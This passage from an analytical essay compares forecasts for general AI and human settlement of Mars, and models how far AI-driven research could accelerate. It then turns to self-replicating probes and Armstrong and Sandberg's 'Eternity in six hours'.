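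Governments are concentrating on the Moon. NASA's Artemis II took astronauts around it in 2026 but didn't land (FOX Weather's *Man vs machine* shows the launch). That February, NASA announced a plan to test its landing craft in Earth orbit before attempting a landing in 2028. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists the test of SpaceX's lander for June 2027 at the earliest. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and to build a research station with Russia in the following decade.

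A lunar landing could therefore come before general AI even if both programmes slip by a year or two. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* gave AGI a 33 per cent chance of arriving before anyone next walked on the Moon. But neither a landing nor a small research station would count as large-scale settlement.

### When will people land on Mars?

In late October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first human landing on Mars was January 2044, according to the page for Kostas's question *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (2022). The page for casens's question *Who will be the first group to land a human on Mars?* (2022) shows that forecasters expected a Chinese landing slightly later. They gave SpaceX a 65 per cent chance of being first, compared with 25 per cent for NASA and 15 per cent for China's space agency.

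| Milestone on Metaculus | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (an easier set of tests) | Mid-2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 1,800 |
| General AI | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 1,900 |
| First people on Mars | October 2025 | January 2044 | November 2036 to May 2057 | 379 |
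| First Chinese landing on Mars with a crew | November 2025 | July 2046 | March 2040 to October 2055 | 34 |

Small groups of forecasters can produce odd results. In November 2025, a group of 22 gave SpaceX a 40 per cent chance of landing a person before 2035, in a forecast shown beside a question by traviswfisher (2018). The larger group in the table gave a 25 per cent chance that anyone, including SpaceX, would do so by November 2036. These forecasts can't both be right, and the larger group's probably deserves more trust.

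All of these Mars forecasts were made before Starship's first orbital flight, which may have made people more optimistic. The flight removed one obstacle, but forecasters in 2025 presumably expected SpaceX to reach orbit eventually, so the median shouldn't move much.

### How likely is AI to come first?

Manifold's *Will there be a crewed mission to Mars before 2040?* lists a market on whether AGI will arrive before a human walks on Mars. In April 2025, traders put the chance at 69 per cent. Such numbers are rough. On the same page, traders gave a Mars walk a 54 per cent chance before 2038 but only a 50 per cent chance before 2039, which is inconsistent because any walk before 2038 is also before 2039.

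The probability can also be estimated from separate forecasts. In late October 2025, when the Mars median was January 2044, the median for general AI was June 2033, with a middle half from October 2028 to June 2045. (Metaculus displayed this forecast beside a related question by Anthony (2020).) In years from that date, the two forecasts were:

- General AI: median 7.6 years, middle half 3.0 to 19.6
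- People on Mars: median 18.2 years, middle half 11.0 to 31.5

Both are close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The natural logarithms of the medians are 2.03 and 2.90. The standard deviations that fit the middle halves are 1.40 for AI and 0.78 for Mars. If the two dates are independent, the chance that AI comes first is

P = Φ((2.90 − 2.03) / √(1.40² + 0.78²)) = Φ(0.54) ≈ 71 per cent

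Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The result is almost the same as Manifold's, but this is partly luck, since the forecasts come from different months and use different definitions.

The probability is only 71 per cent, even though the medians are more than ten years apart, because the AI forecast is so wide. It gives a one-in-four chance that general AI arrives after June 2045, and by then people will more likely than not have reached Mars.

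The dates are probably correlated, though. A world war or a long recession would delay both, and early AI might help engineers reach Mars sooner. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waiting times, the expression under the square root becomes 1.40² + 0.78² − 2 × ρ × 1.40 × 0.78. The table also shows results for the mid-2026 AI forecast with the same Mars forecast.

| Correlation | Chance AI comes first, October 2025 AI forecast | Chance AI comes first, mid-2026 AI forecast |
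|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 68% | 77% |
| 0 | 71% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 95% |

A positive correlation between the arrival dates of transformative AI and a Mars settlement makes AI more likely to come first. The settlement comes first mainly in futures where AI is very late and the settlement isn't, and those futures are less likely if the same causes delay both. The correlation could also be negative, because AI and rocket companies compete for money and engineers, so a boom in one field could hold back the other.

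The estimate so far is for a single landing, which could be a short visit. If a self-sustaining settlement comes 20 years after the landing, which would be very fast, the chance that AI comes first rises from 71 to about 88 per cent, using the October 2025 forecasts and assuming no correlation. Most of the remaining 12 per cent comes from futures in which general AI takes many decades.

### The Mars forecast already includes help from AI

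People who forecast a Mars landing take into account everything they expect to happen, including AI that designs engines or runs factories. A forecaster who expects powerful AI in the 2030s may give an early Mars date for that reason. The gap between June 2033 and January 2044 therefore doesn't measure how much extra time people would need to reach Mars by themselves.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 70 per cent chance that AI arrives and helps people land in 2044, and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive and they land in 2070. The median landing date is 2044, and it would still be 2044 if the forecaster changed the date without AI from 2070 to 2170. The median therefore gives almost no information about when people would land without AI.

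AI could also make the forecast later, because some forecasters may expect it to take funding that would have gone to Mars missions, or to kill everyone. To isolate AI's effect on the forecast, Metaculus would have to ask when people will reach Mars if no general AI appears before, say, 2070.

A settlement would depend on AI even more. SpaceX's plan, as Roytburg describes it, relies on robots to build habitats, grow food and make fuel. AI on Mars would have to control them, because signals take too long to travel to Earth and back. Robots that could do all this could already do a large share of the physical work on Earth. If this plan succeeds, transformative AI will almost have to come before the million-person colony.

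### Is AI simply the easier branch?

AI may be ahead of space settlement because it is easier to develop. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts, and didn't evolve to do calculus or write software. Engineers can use far more material and power, so they should eventually be able to build something better. Space settlement has no comparable example in nature, since all known life depends on Earth. The astronomer Michael Garrett has claimed that civilisations tend to develop advanced AI before they settle other planets.

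An example in nature shows that a technology is possible, but not that it is easy to build. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, yet physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station for more than seventy years. Space travel is also not harder than AI at every level, since people walked on the Moon decades before a computer could hold a conversation. The argument that AI is easier is stronger when it is based on how quickly each field can learn from failure and fund its next attempt.

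Launch windows slow down learning from Mars missions. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *When will Starship land on Mars?* gave a first landing a 26 per cent chance in 2029 and an 18 per cent chance in 2031, but only 4 per cent in 2030, when no ship would be due to arrive. If a Mars programme needs five missions in a row, each using lessons from the one before, the last leaves nearly nine years after the first, however clever the engineers are. Sending many ships at once would help them learn more from each window, and better engines might allow departures at other times. AI developers can start a new experiment on any day.

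AI is also easier to fund than space settlement. Customers already pay for slightly better AI models, which helps to fund the next ones. AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. A half-built Mars colony would have hardly anything to sell, and Roytburg estimates that a colony would need millions of tons of cargo. If each Starship landed 100 tonnes, every million tonnes would take 10,000 landings, or about 900 in each of the eleven launch windows between 2027 and 2050. SpaceX itself expects most of its business to come from outside space settlement, with AI accounting for $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market described in its filing.

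AI also faces physical limits. Automating most work, including physical work, requires chips, power stations and very large numbers of robots. Building these could delay transformative AI for years after AI has become better than people at research. But companies can build all of them on Earth, which already has roads, workers and breathable air.

A settlement must recycle its air and water, grow food and repair its own equipment, and small errors build up in a closed system. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, an artificial ecosystem in Arizona, and oxygen later fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. Mars has no breathable air to pump in. AI might design a better system, but engineers would still want to run it for years before trusting thousands of lives to it.

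Reproduction may be the slowest part of space settlement to test. Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent as strong as on Earth, and on the Moon about a sixth. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in either place. Animal experiments could reveal problems early, but a child born on Mars would still take about two decades to grow up. If low gravity proved harmful, settlers might need rotating habitats, which would add to the cost.

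These biological limits don't apply to mines and factories run by machines. Such industry also counts as large-scale settlement, and it could exist long before a human town on Mars could survive without deliveries from Earth.

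## How far could AI push research before progress levels off?

Machines that can do research would remove the limit that a shrinking population sets on progress. Progress could still level off, but how far it gets first could vary widely. AI might stall early and leave the world with little more technology than people would have developed without it. Or it might do so much research that almost nothing important remained to discover.

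AI's own abilities could also level off long before technology does. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, yet people have gone from stone tools to space telescopes. AI systems that had stopped improving could likewise keep making discoveries.

### The idea equation when AI does the research

Jones's equation for the production of ideas combines the number of researchers, L, with a measure of how hard new ideas have become to find. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists adapt it to AI that does research on AI. A now stands for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research each unit of computing power can do. If C is the amount of computing power, the workforce is

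L = C × A

AI that is twice as efficient therefore provides twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = α × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

As before, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power stays constant, growth speeds up when the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1 (that is, when λ is larger than β) and slows down when it is below 1.

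If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and each doubling of efficiency takes 81 per cent as long as the previous one (2^−0.3). If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones together take another 26 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency after 32 months. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the previous one.

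| Doubling of AI efficiency | Time needed if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 | Time needed if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 4.9 months | 7.4 months |
| 5th | 2.6 months | 13.8 months |
| 10th | 4 weeks | 39 months |
| First ten together | 28 months | 15 years |

Even with slowing growth, AI becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 15 years, and its efficiency never reaches a ceiling in this equation. Jones's Empty Planet has a ceiling because the number of researchers keeps falling, whereas a stock of chips stays constant as long as someone replaces the broken ones. Diminishing returns can therefore make AI progress very slow, but they can't end it by themselves.

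Ord points out that the equation describes researchers who grow in number but not in intelligence. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

### How quickly do AI improvements get harder to find?

Nobody can measure λ and β separately for AI, but economists can estimate their ratio, r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research on it doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. In the examples above, r is 1.6 when growth speeds up and about 0.6 when it slows down.

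Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, discuss estimates of r by the research organisation Epoch AI. The median for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, while the central estimate for chess programs was only 0.8. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

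These estimates come from periods when people did the research, and they rely on counts of researchers, whose average ability may have changed. Even if r is below 1, AI could still be dangerous and improve quickly. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the simple equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's efficiency at the research tasks it can do from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but research still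 has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion needs the returns on both to exceed 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and published figures for that differ by about a factor of ten. The simulations also leave out the computing power that AI companies need for experiments and training. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

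If software research stalls, better hardware might restart it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would make AI progress accelerate. The chance rises to 75 per cent if AI also takes over chip research, and to 90 per cent if robots build the chips and their factories too. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and war. Progress driven by hardware would also start more slowly, since training a new model takes about three months but building a chip factory takes years.

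### Why growth wouldn't become infinite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to follow the equation all the way to infinite capability. The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but in practice an AI system has to design, train and test a better one before that one can help with its own successor. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

If every round of AI improvement takes three months, only 40 rounds fit into ten years. Each may multiply AI's capability by an enormous number, but the capability will still be finite after 40 rounds. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never take less than a day.

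To reach infinity by a particular date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for all the rounds together to take a finite time. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + …, which never exceeds 24 months. If instead the second round takes a half of 12 months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but too slowly. AI would complete about 12,000 of them in ten years, but infinitely many would take an infinite time.

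How much AI improves in each round hardly matters for this result. With infinitely many rounds, adding the same small amount each time is enough to reach infinity. But if the generation time stops shrinking, no amount of improvement per round can produce infinite growth in finite time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may contain more doublings than the last. Ord considers such growth much more likely than growth to infinity.

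A generation time near zero seems unlikely because some parts of AI development are slow. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and trying out a better training method takes months. An AI system can rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes to make to them if the system itself stays the same.

### Four phases and six ceilings

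Assuming that AI improves by a constant percentage in each round, Ord describes a plausible course in four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. AI improves exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Improvements run out, and AI's capability levels off.

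How capable AI is at the end depends on which limit it meets first. Ord lists six.

| Ceiling | Why AI might improve no further |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows |
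| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design |
| Training data | The available data lack much of what AI would need to learn, especially things people never put into words |
| Earlier limits | The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that it can't overcome |

Some of these ceilings could be temporary. If silicon chips were the limit, people and AI systems could spend as long as they liked looking for another material. The limit on resources wouldn't prevent space settlement, because a civilisation could reach it only by using most of the Sun's energy, which would require enormous industry in space.

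A lack of training data is more worrying for Mars. AI has improved quickly in mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers at once. Ord warns that AI may level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited computing power. No settlement has ever fed itself on Mars, so AI would have to learn from small greenhouses and sealed habitats, and some mistakes would show up only after years of operation. But running more experiments would supply the missing data and raise this limit.

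### How much room does physics leave?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much *effective compute* could grow. This measure counts better software as extra computing power. If new software gets the same result with half as many calculations, effective compute has doubled.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Running total |
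|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Better chips | 10^6 | 10^18 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 10^5 | 10^23 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | 10^9 | 10^32 |

The software estimate starts from the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and Forethought assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29. If GPT-6 were about as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as many calculations. People also spend only a small part of their lives studying, and evolution had to build brains out of living cells, so the best possible learner might be 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than the human brain. The total possible efficiency gain over GPT-6 would then be 10^9 to 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle.

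The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. Today's chips do about 10^13 calculations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^19 for ordinary designs. Chips that avoid erasing information might do better.

According to Davidson and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone would allow about four more such improvements, and better chips another two.

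Physical limits therefore seem to allow AI a great deal of room to grow on Earth. Only the last factor of a billion requires a Dyson swarm, and a civilisation that had built one would already have settled space on a large scale. AI could still stall far below these limits, but it would have to be for some reason other than a shortage of energy or matter.

### A century of progress in a decade

Extra research effort doesn't speed up technology in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much effort it would take to fit a century of progress, at the recent pace, into ten years. They use the original idea equation for the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. In the long run, technology then grows at this rate:

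growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / β

Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which gives technology growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort would have to grow by 40 per cent a year. It would also need a large jump at the start, because otherwise technology would reach the new rate only after a delay. A tenfold jump would be enough if researchers never duplicated each other's work. With duplication, represented by a λ of 0.75, the jump is 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold. Ten years of 40 per cent growth would then multiply research effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

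MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to provide far more than that. They estimate that the combined research ability of all AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year in 2025, because models became roughly ten times as efficient to run each year and the stock of chips for running them grew 2.5-fold. They consider the decade that begins when AI contributes as much to research as people do, which they thought would probably happen within twenty years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year during that decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. Technology would become about 50 times as advanced, which would take more than 300 years at the recent pace.

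At 1.25 per cent a year, technology becomes about 3.5 times as advanced in a century. If that much progress happened in a decade, and a Mars city needed twice today's knowledge, as in the earlier illustration, the world would reach that level in about six years.

The calculation so far assumes that research requires only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore repeat it with laboratories, equipment and physical work included, which account for about 30 per cent of research spending. If none of these grew, thinking would have to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They use 10,000-fold to be safe, which is still far less than the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

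That adjustment is too small if some experiments have to be done one after another. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an alternative suggested by Phil Trammell, in which each extra researcher adds less because the work that people can split up runs out. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the fact that ideas would also get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a century of progress in a decade is no longer a clear result.

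### Experiments that take fixed time

Even clever designers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Concrete takes time to set, crops take time to grow, and engineers may have to run an air recycler for most of ten years to find out whether it lasts that long.

Suppose that a project takes ten years and that nobody can speed up 20 per cent of it. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the fixed part still takes two years and the rest takes 0.8. The whole project now takes 2.8 years, so it is about 3.6 times as fast:

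overall speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

Even AI that finished the rest instantly would make the project only five times as fast.

| Share that nobody can speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Once AI is fast, the length of the fixed part matters more than the AI's speed. On the ten-year project, going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves less than nine months, while cutting the fixed part from two years to one saves a year.

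Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* raises a similar doubt. It accepts that AI might quickly become far better than human experts once it automates AI research, but questions whether enough such AIs could build the technologies of science fiction within a couple of years, because a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle. Chan and colleagues also allow that AI far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and obtaining special materials take time.

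The time experiments take is a strong objection to forecasts that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop. If building a city on Mars took 30 steps in a row, each requiring a two-year experiment, the experiments would take 60 years, but the delay wouldn't prevent the last one from succeeding.

### Can researchers avoid the wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply first that overall progress is an average. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enormously while particle physics made no progress. This supports their claim about total progress more than it supports expecting any particular invention. A Mars city, for example, needs progress in sealed farming, and advances in mathematics wouldn't make up for a lack of it.

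Researchers can also run experiments in parallel. A team with one test greenhouse might try ten crop mixtures in ten years, but with a thousand greenhouses it could try a thousand mixtures in one year. Robots could make this much cheaper. But testing whether the soil still works after ten years takes ten years, however many greenhouses the team has.

Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to match one year of its output. They add that laboratory methods reveal details AlphaFold leaves out, some of which matter for drugs. AlphaFold was also trained on structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. No such measurements exist for human pregnancy in Martian gravity, so a simulation of it would have little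 data to build on.

Choosing better experiments is probably the most general reply. When laboratory time is scarce and thinking is abundant, it makes sense to use the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to decide what to test and to analyse the results. In the ten-year project, choosing better tests might cut the fixed part from two years to one. With the other eight years of work cut to 0.8, the project would take 1.8 years, making it 5.6 times as fast instead of 3.6.

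These replies make a large acceleration plausible, but the speed-up will differ greatly between fields. Progress will be slowest where each test takes years and depends on the results of the one before, and space settlement requires an unusual amount of such testing.

### How much has AI sped up research so far?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns AI research itself. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

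Neither number measures how much AI speeds up research. If writing code took 30 per cent of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. METR measured a much smaller gain than Anthropic's employees reported. The employees relied on their impressions, and people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without help.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains aren't yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. A tentative extrapolation suggests that by mid-2028, AI will complete AI research projects that take months.

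Slow processes already affect AI research, even though it doesn't depend on growing plants or treating patients. Large training runs can take three months or more. AI developers also use up text from the internet faster than people write it, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to sustain the current pace. Developers increasingly get around this by letting models learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and so far the bottlenecks have changed how AI improves more than they have slowed it down.

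### What AI researchers expect

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty.

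The survey also presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. All three answers have barely changed since 2016.

A typical respondent therefore expected a long gap between machines that can do everything and dramatically faster technological progress. That fits the view that experiments and construction will hold things up for a while. But being an expert in AI doesn't help someone predict how quickly a laboratory can test a drug or a rocket engine. About 300 people answered each question in the latest round, which took place before AI agents could do long software tasks. The survey also had no question about whether progress might end, and respondents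 who doubted that it would speed up may have expected it to continue at the present pace.

### A plateau below Mars, or far above it

For AI progress to stall and leave Mars out of reach, AI would probably have to remain a tool that can't do research without people. The ceiling in Jones's model would then still apply, although the tool would raise it. Take the earlier example, in which the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year and knowledge can never exceed 1.59 times today's level. If AI permanently makes every researcher s times as productive, the ceiling becomes

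A* = A₀ × (1 + 3 × s)^(1/3)

If s is 2, knowledge levels off at 1.91 times today's level, just short of the 2 that the imaginary Mars city requires. If s is 3.6, as in the ten-year project, it levels off at 2.28 times today's level, and the world learns enough to build the city after about a century. Both results depend on an invented requirement and an uncertain value of β, but they show that even a modest, one-off improvement in research could determine whether a shrinking population ever reaches Mars.

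AI that could replace researchers would avoid this ceiling even if it then stopped improving. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches the best human AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. About ten million people do research worldwide. If machines made the research workforce ten times as large and kept it there, knowledge in Jones's model would double in about 23 years, rather than the 230 it would take with today's workforce. Duplicated work and slow experiments would make this take longer, perhaps by decades, but the machine workforce wouldn't disappear in the meantime.

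For research to run out before space settlement is possible, AI must therefore stall before it can do research by itself, the population must keep shrinking, and the remaining researchers must be unable to supply the missing knowledge, even with AI's help. This could happen, but AI's recent progress makes such a stall look less likely than it did two years ago. A ban or a catastrophe could also keep technology from getting that far, even if research hadn't run out.

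Technology could plateau far above that level, once AI has found nearly everything important that physics allows. If AI fits centuries of discovery into each decade, this might happen within a single lifetime. Someone who grew up with constant new inventions might later see almost none, and could reasonably say that progress had stopped. But their civilisation would know how to build a city on Mars, unless physics or biology makes that impossible.

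A civilisation whose technology has been flat for a century might find it hard to tell whether it has reached the limits of what is possible or stalled before reaching them. It can find some clues by comparing its technology with nature. For example, if its best computers still need far more power than a human brain to do the same work, it has more to discover.

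## How soon after transformative AI could space settlement begin?

Building a city on Mars would require mining metal, generating power and launching ships, so the speed of industry matters as much as the speed of research. If robots can build more robots, machines could start large-scale settlement within a few decades of transformative AI, and perhaps within one decade. Self-sustaining communities of people would take longer, because faster industry wouldn't speed up pregnancy or childhood.

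### Forecasts of two years and of ten

One of the boldest forecasts, quoted by Epoch AI, comes from METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably need only a year or two to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule).

Even one such flight would take an enormous amount of energy. A kilogram moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light has about 5.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, as much as the world uses in nearly eight hours. A ten-tonne ship would have as much as the world uses in almost nine years. Sending a spacecraft this fast therefore requires either a tiny payload or an economy much larger than today's.

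In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Cotra described how that economy might arise. She thinks that AI will probably become better than the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. It could then direct human workers to build robots. Within a year or two, those robots might be gathering raw materials, running chip factories and doing the repairs. Cotra is very unsure how hard this will be. If it takes two years, AI might have designed a near-light-speed spacecraft by then, but it would hardly have had time to build the industry needed to launch one.

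On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the last stage of this process AI production supremacy, the point at which mines, chip factories and power plants would be more productive with no people in them. Cotra thinks people would also only get in the way of sending things to space or terraforming a planet, so settlement would go ahead with AIs carrying it out instead of people.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more tentative. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) speculated about discoveries up to 2035 and wrote that "maybe" the world would go from solving high-energy physics one year to "beginning space colonization" the next. "Beginning" might mean only a few robots digging on the Moon. Altman's reasoning resembles Cotra's. People would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then run the whole supply chain that makes more robots,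 chip factories and data centres.

*The future will be weirder than that* supposes that people would develop self-replicating probes within 500 years, so AI that works 100 times faster would need about five. This holds only if every step speeds up equally. If 5 per cent of the work still took as long as before, for example because it required long tests, the whole project would take about 30 years.

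### How hard is the technology?

None of these forecasts rests on a detailed estimate of how hard the spacecraft would be to build. In July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho argued in the Epoch AI newsletter that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies are. Forecasts of economic growth don't fill this gap, because someone could know that world output would rise a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone would reach the stars.

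Denain and Ho propose a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for instance a self-replicating probe that launches its copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Fix some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would take, or what resources they would need.

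Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by considering a billion AIs no better than top human experts, which are much easier to reason about. If these AIs could build the probe within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, we would learn less, since smarter AIs might find a route they had missed, but we would at least learn which extra abilities the forecast depends on.

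The third step relies on *exploratory engineering*, which means using known physics to work out what future engineers could build. In one success, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. In another, Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they were used. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and left out failures. Exploratory engineering is also better at showing that something is possible than at predicting when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky's equation, for example, gave no indication of how long it would take to reach space.

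### Probes to every galaxy within reach

In *Eternity in six hours*, the best-known study of this kind in space settlement, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether humanity could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy still reachable despite the expansion of the universe. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and that machines can do any task people can.

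"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, has a mass of 30 grams. For comparison, the paper notes that an acorn can weigh one gram and grows into a tree, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. If data could be stored as densely as in DNA, the replicator's AI and blueprints would weigh only a few grams. The paper's upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, based on a cautious 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

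A probe has nothing to catch it at the other end, so it must carry a rocket to brake with. The mass it needs is

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) / u)

Here m₁ is the mass of the replicator, m₀ is the mass of the whole probe at launch, v is its speed, c is the speed of light, and u measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. A nuclear fission rocket has a u of about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe must then have a launch mass about a million times the replicator's mass, or 31 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 35 tonnes.

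| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to supply the launch energy | Same with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
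| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without a rocket would go only to very distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would slow them on the way.

To launch the probes, Armstrong and Sandberg suggest fixed machines such as coilguns, which accelerate an object with magnetic coils. Launching all the fusion probes takes 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which a Dyson swarm captures a third and the launchers lose half, so

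time = 1.37 × 10^30 / (3.8 × 10^26 × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds

That is the six hours of the title.

### Taking Mercury apart

Building the swarm would take much longer than six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg would make it from Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would form a layer about half a millimetre thick, which is plenty for mirrors. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls dismantling a planet the conservative option, because avoiding it would mean counting on super-materials.

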